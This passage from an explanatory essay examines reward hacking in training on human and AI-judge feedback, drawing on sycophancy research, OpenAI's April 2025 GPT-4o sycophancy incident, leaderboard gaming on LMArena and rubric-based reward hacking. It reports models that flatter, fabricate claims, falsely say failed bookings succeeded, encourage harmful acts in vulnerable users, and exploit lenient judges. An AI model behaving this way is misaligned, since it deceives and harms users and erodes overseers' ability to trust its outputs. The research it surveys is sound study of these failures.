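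When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward, correctness rose even on the reading questions, which complicates this explanation. If those runs used the same shortened stories, which the paper doesn't specify, the policy must have been able to improve without the rest of the text. Perhaps the wording of the answer options gave clues, or the minority of answerable questions was enough to learn from. In that case, the reward model's inability to recognize correct answers did more harm than the policy's lack of information.

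The programming result may be the more reliable of the two, because its faults are milder and the critics themselves doubt that those faults explain most of it. But the reward came from two easy tests chosen to resemble what evaluators do, not from human ratings. The model predictably got better at passing easy tests. It is more surprising that the evaluators, who could write any tests they liked, wrote ones that the bad programs could pass.

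How much this matters in practice depends on how often real raters resemble the reward model that lacked the story. Developers can sometimes fix this easily by giving the rater the document, but in other cases no such document exists or the rater couldn't use it. Someone judging a long legal analysis or an unfamiliar proof may have every relevant page and still be unable to tell whether the conclusion follows. The original setup is unrealistic as a reading test, but it may be a fair model of those cases, which will become more common as models take on work that fewer people can check. Developers can also give raters help, such as critiques written by another model, though Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

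There is some evidence from other setups. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF on several benchmarks. After training, more than 80 percent of its responses got the top rating for satisfaction. In a marketplace benchmark, it also used more of all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured:

- empty rhetoric
- weasel words
- claims that nobody had verified
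- paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true

This shows approval and misleading language increasing together, as Wen and colleagues would predict. It doesn't show whether readers became worse at telling good answers from bad ones, which is the more worrying part of their result.

### What a rater may face from a stronger model

The models in these experiments were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Current systems argue far better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, with people who persuade for a living or in competitions. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

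In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Some had a neutral chat about something else instead, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
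|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement of about one point was too small to distinguish from chance.

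The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it provided. Its average reply had 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation, down from about 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

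The listeners could hardly tell which claims were accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Raters who give high marks to answers that seem informative could therefore reward invented facts.

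This resembles the fabricated statistics in the reading experiment, but the researchers had instructed these models to persuade, whereas RLHF merely gives a model more reward when people approve of its answers. The listeners were also discussing political opinions, which have no correct answers to check against, and were not paid to find mistakes. A rater can examine an answer closely and often has another to compare it with. However, the evaluators hired by Wen and colleagues had the source text and a financial incentive to be accurate, and a much weaker model still misled them.

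The result with the slowed-down AI suggests that, as a precaution, developers could show raters shorter answers with few enough claims that they can check each one. This might not work, because Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together, and speed matters less to someone reading a finished answer. Short answers also leave out useful detail, and some questions can't be answered in 50 words.

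The persuasion affected spending, at least in small amounts. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence. These effects had faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months later. The AI's effect on political attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

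Fading offers little protection in RLHF, because raters normally judge an answer right after reading it, when the effect is strongest. *RLHS* (2025) tests training on hindsight feedback, which is given after a simulation has shown what an answer would lead to. In its human study, which also used a marketplace task, people were at first marginally more satisfied with a model trained on immediate feedback, but their satisfaction dropped sharply once they learned how things had turned out. The model trained on hindsight feedback left people more satisfied in the long run and benefited them more by an objective measure. However, the faults of a purchase show up fairly soon. To judge advice about a career or a scientific claim, a developer would have to wait much longer or trust the simulation much more.

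## Do models trained on human approval learn to flatter?

Raters can reward a bad answer even when the model hasn't misled them. Suppose a user writes that people use only 10 percent of their brains. One answer corrects the mistake, and another agrees and adds encouraging advice. A rater may prefer the second answer because it is friendlier, even knowing it is wrong, or because they share the misconception. Either way, the reward model learns to score agreement a little higher. After training, the policy can end up agreeing much more often than the raters' mild preference would suggest.

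### The first systematic evidence

Early tests for sycophancy mostly used multiple-choice questions from imaginary users who stated their views. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks and found sycophancy in all of them.

The assistants praised an argument or a poem more if the user claimed to like it, and criticized it more if the user claimed to dislike it. They also gave way when challenged. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, but when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologized and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. The assistants also discussed a famous poem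 as the work of whichever poet the user named, although they could identify the real author if asked.

Some deference is sensible, since a user who objects may have information the model lacks. But "Are you sure?" adds no information about rice, and the assistants often gave way even after saying they were highly confident.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the data that developers train on. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had marked the more helpful answer of each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature contributed to people's choices:

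*P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)*

Each *φ* is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each *α* is that feature's weight, and *σ* converts the total into a probability. The model predicted 71.3 percent of choices outside its training data, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percent. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped an answer win. So the raters valued the truth, but they also had a small preference for agreement that a reward model could learn.

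Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions to test what happens when truth and agreement conflict. For each one, they generated thousands of answers that agreed with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem a little, because a correction without an explanation isn't a very good answer. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answers still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, and they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the users who held the misconception, so they had no pride at stake, but they weren't allowed to look anything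 up.

The evidence that training on human approval makes models more sycophantic was mixed. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased and it repeated more of users' mistakes about poems. But when Sharma and colleagues had an earlier model write up to 32 answers and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

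### When training enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a slight bias grows and when it doesn't. They start from the standard mathematical description of RLHF, which includes a penalty for moving the policy too far from the model it started as. In the ideal case, the trained policy gives an answer *y* a probability proportional to

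*(probability of y before training) × e^(βr)*

where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how hard training pushes. If a user has stated something false, the change in how often the model agrees is

*p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z*

Here *p* is how often the model agreed before training. The average of *e^(βr)* is *m₁* among agreeing answers, *m₀* among correcting answers and *Z* among all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when *m₁* is larger than *m₀*. When β is small, this condition reduces to agreeing answers having a higher average reward than correcting ones.

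A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time, and the reward model learns this perfectly. Agreement then earns about 0.2 more reward than correction. If the model agreed with the false claim half the time before training, the same rater preference will make it agree 55 percent of the time when *β* is 1 and 88 percent when *β* is 10.

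The factor *p(1 − p)* slows the rise in agreement when a model rarely agrees to begin with. At the same high pressure, a model that started out agreeing 1 percent of the time would end up agreeing only 7 percent of the time, because it rarely writes an agreeing answer for training to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. They measure the raters' bias as the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, which gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones. If raters chose the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5 percent of the time in the tenth, the average would be slightly negative. The reward model would favor correction even though raters favored agreement in most pairs.

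They also measured how often real reward models have this bias. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring answer from larger batches, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the rest. This may help explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, since the same reward can make a model more sycophantic about one subject and less so about another.

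Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim:

*λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀))*

In the example above, the penalty would be 0.2, just enough to cancel the advantage. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change, in a precise sense, that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had. Applying it also requires knowing which of the user's claims are false and detecting agreement, which may be implicit in what an answer leaves out. A policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The researchers haven't trained a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers.

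They also suggest, without testing it, that the bias will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer. An independent rater shares only some of that person's mistaken beliefs. Users who click a thumbs-up button are always rating answers to their own prompts, while paid annotators often are not.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

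By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin". The second, dated May 2, was much more detailed.

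OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the clicks.

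The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks before release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, which it called a "vibe check". Some of them said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

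The favorable A/B results also reflected human judgment. OpenAI combined many users' quick reactions to answers in their own conversations into a few numbers. The testers were a much smaller group, but they had spent longer with the model and knew OpenAI's written principles for how it should behave. They also judged the model as a whole, while a user clicking thumbs-up judges one answer. A single compliment may be welcome and harmless, so flattery can be much easier to notice after a dozen.

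The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because its results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in the test for the same reason it had done well in training.

The episode doesn't show how reliable the testers are in general, because OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. A company that stopped every launch over a vague complaint would rarely release anything. But OpenAI could have delayed this update long enough to find out what was bothering the testers, which is roughly what Campbell recommended when figures conflict with the judgment of people on the spot.

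OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The company had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, so it promised to tell users about small changes.

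### Learning which users to manipulate

Researchers had warned about this kind of training roughly five months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from simulated users. Other language models played the users in four settings where the researchers expected problems.

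| Setting | What the simulated user was like | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of support | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and disliked hearing about errors | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
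| Advice | Was unsure about trying something harmful, and gave better ratings after doing it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Revealed a political opinion in the question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The model had already had safety training and mostly behaved well at first, but the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behavior.

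Not all real users would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users reacted badly to harmful encouragement, but a minority, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, reacted well. Even when this minority made up only 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged harmful behavior only with them. It did the same when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so it could use other clues.

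Such targeting is hard to detect with an average, because a random sample of conversations will look fine if the model behaves well with 98 percent of users. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and on a test for toxic language, and often found little or no change. The model that targeted 2 percent of users showed no difference from the original model.

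The fixes had limited success. Williams and colleagues mixed in conversations from standard safety datasets, up to 75 percent of the training data. The model's scores on the tests improved, but it behaved about as harmfully in the therapy setting as before. They then tried having a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the booking model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and began steering users away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The second model had trouble recognizing this tactic as manipulation.

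When Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy model write private notes before answering, the notes almost always justified encouraging the user by appealing to the user's well-being, which might reassure a developer who read them. The researchers call this reasoning "motivated", but caution that a model's notes may not show how it arrived at an answer.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers simulated the users and chose how they would react. Williams and colleagues say that an experiment with real people would be costly and, in settings like these, possibly unethical. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would react this way, which seems plausible.

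OpenAI's update is the closest thing to a real test so far, and it supports only part of the warning. Users' clicks probably helped make a commercial model more sycophantic. OpenAI doesn't report that the model singled out vulnerable people, but it says that memory, which lets ChatGPT use what it has learned about a user, sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Training on paid annotators' ratings is safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

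### Public votes as a ranking

Users' preferences also decide one of the best-known rankings of language models, on LMArena, a voting site that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Voters compare two models without knowing which ones they are. The site estimates each model's strength by finding the scores that best fit all the votes, so a model gets more credit for beating a strong opponent. The scores work like chess ratings, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests.

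When people ask their own questions on LMArena, it measures which answers they prefer. Those preferences depend on how useful and accurate an answer seems, and also on how it looks. In *Does style matter?* (August 2024), the operators at LMSYS analyzed the effect of length and formatting, such as headings and bold text. They had wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Adjusting the scores for length and formatting changed the order, and they concluded that style has a strong effect.

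LMArena later noticed that newer models were becoming more emotionally expressive, and its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to emojis and positive or negative tone. But the study only observed votes and didn't vary the tone of otherwise identical answers, so the more cheerful answers might also have been better. *Style Over Substance* (2025) gives a more direct reason for concern, because its evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

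Votes still reflect ability. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates in a draft paper that improvements in model intelligence account for 61 percent of the average user's gain in welfare, and 71 percent of the gain in coding. People can often tell whether code works by running it, so appearance probably matters less there.

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model on LMArena, where it reached second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labeled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public release, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. They soon noticed that the public model didn't write the same expressive answers full of emojis. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests (The Decoder, 2025). It also said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize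 for human preference", in a statement that Willison reproduced.

Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models. LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so we can't attribute the whole drop to emojis. But the drop shows that tuning a model for voters can produce a ranking that is a poor guide to the model people can use.

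Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described how companies could benefit from votes without any special training, by testing several unnamed versions of a model on the site and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model to voters less often than its rivals' models.

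Part of the benefit is luck, because every score has some random error and the best of many scores tends to be too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error on the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from ordinary noise. The two sides disagree about how much it benefits. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing ten versions added about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing twenty added about 50. LMArena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the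 gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive.

The identical copies allow a rough check. Their margins of error were about 20 points. If these are the usual 95 percent margins, the luckiest of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average, which is closer to LMArena's estimate than to the simulation's. A model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53 percent of contests, but 20 extra points would still move a model up several places, at least until more votes came in.

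LMArena argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This assumes that the version voters like best is the best one. If voters slightly favor flattery or emojis, a company that tests 27 versions and keeps the winner also selects for them, even if nobody there intends to. Picking the highest-scoring answer had the same effect in Shapira and colleagues' experiment.

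Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on data from the site raised its success rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that this test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain might not carry over to the real leaderboard.

After the criticism, LMArena said it would state that every company may test several versions before release. If a company had tested more than ten at once, LMArena would mark the score as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still concludes that private testing biases the scores. New votes can correct for luck in a score but not for a preference that most voters share, because they come from the same public.

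### Sycophancy in 2026

The problem appears to persist. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 openly available models from five families at every available stage of training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, largely kept their answers when a user objected, but every model that had gone through later training sometimes abandoned a correct answer.

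These figures aren't directly comparable with Claude 1.3's 98 percent in 2023, because the models and tests are different, so sycophancy may well have become less frequent. Closed commercial assistants may also behave differently from open models. But later assistants still give in to objections.

Yao and colleagues also found that when the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the later-stage models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. In the theory of Shapira and colleagues, training should have little effect on a model that is sure of its answer whatever the user thinks. But a model can be sure of an answer when asked neutrally and much less sure after an objection.

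The theory also has trouble explaining how a behavior that base models hardly show could become so common. Rewarding agreement has little effect if the model almost never agrees, unless the training pressure is very strong. Models may first learn to give in from the example conversations they imitate before reinforcement learning, and rewards may then strengthen the habit. Sharma and colleagues had likewise found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began.

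Sycophancy may also be more than one problem. Yao and colleagues distinguish two behaviors with different origins. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed types across 948 situations in which a user put social pressure on a model. A classifier given only the model's answers could hardly tell the types apart (57.8 percent accuracy), but they were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from the fourteenth layer onward. A fix for one type might therefore leave the others in place, and a developer who read only the answers might not notice.

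Researchers also rarely ask people whether they find a model's answers flattering. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this research and found five main ways of measuring sycophancy, none of which checked whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. Asking them would help separate flattery from ordinary politeness, but it would probably miss the most successful flattery, since people who enjoy an answer may not think of it as flattery.

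## Does turning judgment into a written rubric prevent gaming?

A written rubric gives a rater or AI judge less opportunity to reward confidence or flattery, because they have to check the answer against a list of requirements. Similarly, self-presentation seems to influence job interviewers less when they settle their questions beforehand. But a rubric also gives whoever is being judged a fixed target, and teachers were arguing about the consequences long before anyone used rubrics to train AI models.

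### The dispute over marking essays

Teachers took up rubrics partly to be fair to students. According to ASCD's *Making Assessment Meaningful*, students who don't know what good work looks like have nothing to aim for, and a well-written rubric can help teachers score more accurately and fairly. Bloxham's *Mark My Words* reports similar reasoning in British universities, where official guidance described clear information about assessment as a protection against inconsistent marking.

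Mabry (1999), in *Writing to the Rubric*, accepted that standardizing writing tests makes scores more reliable and ranking easier, but objected that standardized writing is not good writing, because good writing requires individual expression. A student who knows that markers want a thesis, three supporting points and a conclusion can supply them all without having anything to say.

Sadler (2009) developed the objection further in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*. In analytic grading, a marker rates the work on each preset criterion separately, then combines the ratings by a rule, commonly a weighted sum. In holistic grading, the marker first forms a view of the whole work, then explains it using whichever criteria turn out to matter for that work.

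Sadler argues that holistic grading and grading against preset criteria would give many works different grades even if markers never made mistakes, because preset criteria often miss special characteristics that a well-run holistic appraisal can capture. For example, a history essay might be strong because of one unexpected comparison that no criterion mentions and that would be out of place in most other essays.

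He limits the argument to open-ended work such as essays, designs and performances. For some technical tasks, a few criteria can cover everything that matters, such as whether a solution works, how efficient it is and whether it handles difficult cases. He also accepts that there is no independent way to check a teacher's judgment of quality, so if the two methods give different grades, the difference alone doesn't show which grade is right.

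Dawes found that experts were better at judging separate features than at combining them into a verdict, which seems to support using a rubric. But he could compare predictions with what happened later, and no later event shows what grade an essay deserved. His formulas also worked on cases that nobody had shaped to fit them, such as biopsies, whereas students can put more of whatever earns marks into their essays.

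Comparative judgment keeps the overall verdict and tries to make it more consistent. Markers read two essays at a time and say only which is better, and a statistical model turns many of these choices into a scale. In a common version,

*P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))*

where *a* and *b* are the two essays' positions on the scale. LMArena ranks language models from public votes in much the same way.

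A rough calculation shows how many comparisons this takes. Suppose an essay one standard deviation better than another wins 73 percent of the time, and markers mostly see well-matched pairs. Ten comparisons per essay then give a reliability of about 0.71, meaning that about 71 percent of the variation in scores comes from differences between the essays rather than from chance. Thirty comparisons per essay give about 0.88. Since each comparison involves two essays, 100 essays would need 500 or 1,500 comparisons in total. Real figures will depend on how much the essays differ and how well the pairs are matched.

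Extra comparisons don't remove a bias that most markers share, such as a preference for long essays, and students can discover that bias without seeing a rubric.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Developers use rubrics to train models on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as giving medical advice. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method, which they credit to the 2025 paper *Rubrics as Rewards* and related work. Each question comes with its own list of weighted criteria. An AI judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each one, and the policy's reward is

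*R = (Σ₊ w g + Σ₋ |w| (1 − g)) / Σ |w|*

*w* is a criterion's weight, and *g* is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if not. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe things the answer should do. The second covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, so an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault. The result lies between 0 and 1. The formula is nearly the weighted sum that Sadler criticized, but it uses yes-or-no verdicts instead of ratings.

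Suppose a parent asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury in toddlers. The weights and answers in this example are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the usual age range | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why young children are at risk | 3 | No | Yes |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Contains a false medical claim | −5 | No | Yes |

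The short answer scores (5 + 0 + 2 + 5) / 15, or 0.80. The long one scores (5 + 3 + 2 + 0) / 15, or 0.67, because it loses the points for accuracy.

The long answer can get a perfect score in two ways. If the judge overlooks the false claim, the long answer's score rises to 15/15. If the rubric omits a criterion about false claims, the long answer scores 10/10 and the short answer only 7/10. A better judge would fix the first failure but not the second, where the judge has applied the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to tell these two failures apart.

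### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. The training judge was the cheaper GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

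Before choosing the two judges, the researchers compared their verdicts with the panel's on answers from the untrained model. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical verdicts and 76 percent of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

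| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was for things that no panel member could find in the answers. Medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies showed a similar pattern, so it isn't limited to very small models.

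Some of this may not be reward hacking. A judge that makes random mistakes will also start crediting some criteria wrongly, and these mistakes make up a larger share of new credit once the model stops improving. The panel's own score for the medical answers is stronger evidence of reward hacking, because it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36 while the weak judge's score kept rising.

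The same decline appeared on HealthBench, a separate test of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Training with the weak judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but the score then fell to 0.277. (Mahmoud and colleagues say the model lost a quarter of its gain, but these figures imply about a fifth.) With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. HealthBench also uses an AI judge with rubrics, but neither that judge nor those rubrics had been used in training.

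The researchers had another model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the judge had made:

- In 36 percent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated.
- In 29 percent, the judge accepted a related idea, or simply the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

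The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have exploited the same few kinds of leniency more and more often.

These findings depend on how good the panel is. Mahmoud and colleagues tested its members against medical and science experts, using a score on which 100 means perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79 and 81. On this test, the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was as good as the panel, with a score of 80, and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 75 to 76. The test used answers from older models that had not been trained to score well with any of these judges, so the weak judge could be considerably worse on answers from models that had. Still, some of what looks like a judge's mistake may be a mistake by the panel.

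Grading with three leading models throughout training is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a cheaper sign that a model had stopped improving. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

*gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)]*

They averaged this over the tokens in each answer. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judges, this happened well before the end of training, although nothing in the training reward indicated a reason to stop.

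These tests also show how much it helps to see the criteria. When the untrained model was shown the medical rubric, it scored 0.75 with the panel without having learned anything new. That was three times its score without the rubric and higher than it scored at any point in training. A student who sees the marking criteria before writing an essay may likewise score much higher without having become a better writer, although a student can also learn from good criteria.

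### When the rubric leaves something out

To study the second failure, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its answers to 500 questions with those of the untrained model. The panel members did the comparing, once with the rubrics and once without them. With the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. Without them, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. (The paper's counts for the 432 questions without ties imply slightly higher figures, 86.3 and 82.2 percent.)

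Without the rubrics, the judges rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several dimensions of quality.

| | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers covered more, but they were nearly three times as long (5,778 characters, up from 2,086) and contained more false claims. Using a stronger judge in training helped but didn't solve the problem. In medicine, GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

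Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is the kind of criteria the rubrics contain. They had a model classify nearly 13,000 criteria, and 90.2 percent of the weight was on things an answer should include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. Only 8.6 percent was on being correct or avoiding faults. Listing facts that should appear in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or wander off the subject.

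*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from the same collection of rubrics, RubricHub, which was largely produced by automated methods. The rubric has 16 criteria for answering a question about the usual age range for nursemaid's elbow. To meet them all, an answer must use each of two technical names for the injury at least twice, include the exact phrase "ligament laxity", have a section titled "Upper Age Limit", list at least three anatomical factors and also be brief. A doctor could answer the question well in one sentence and still fail most of these requirements.

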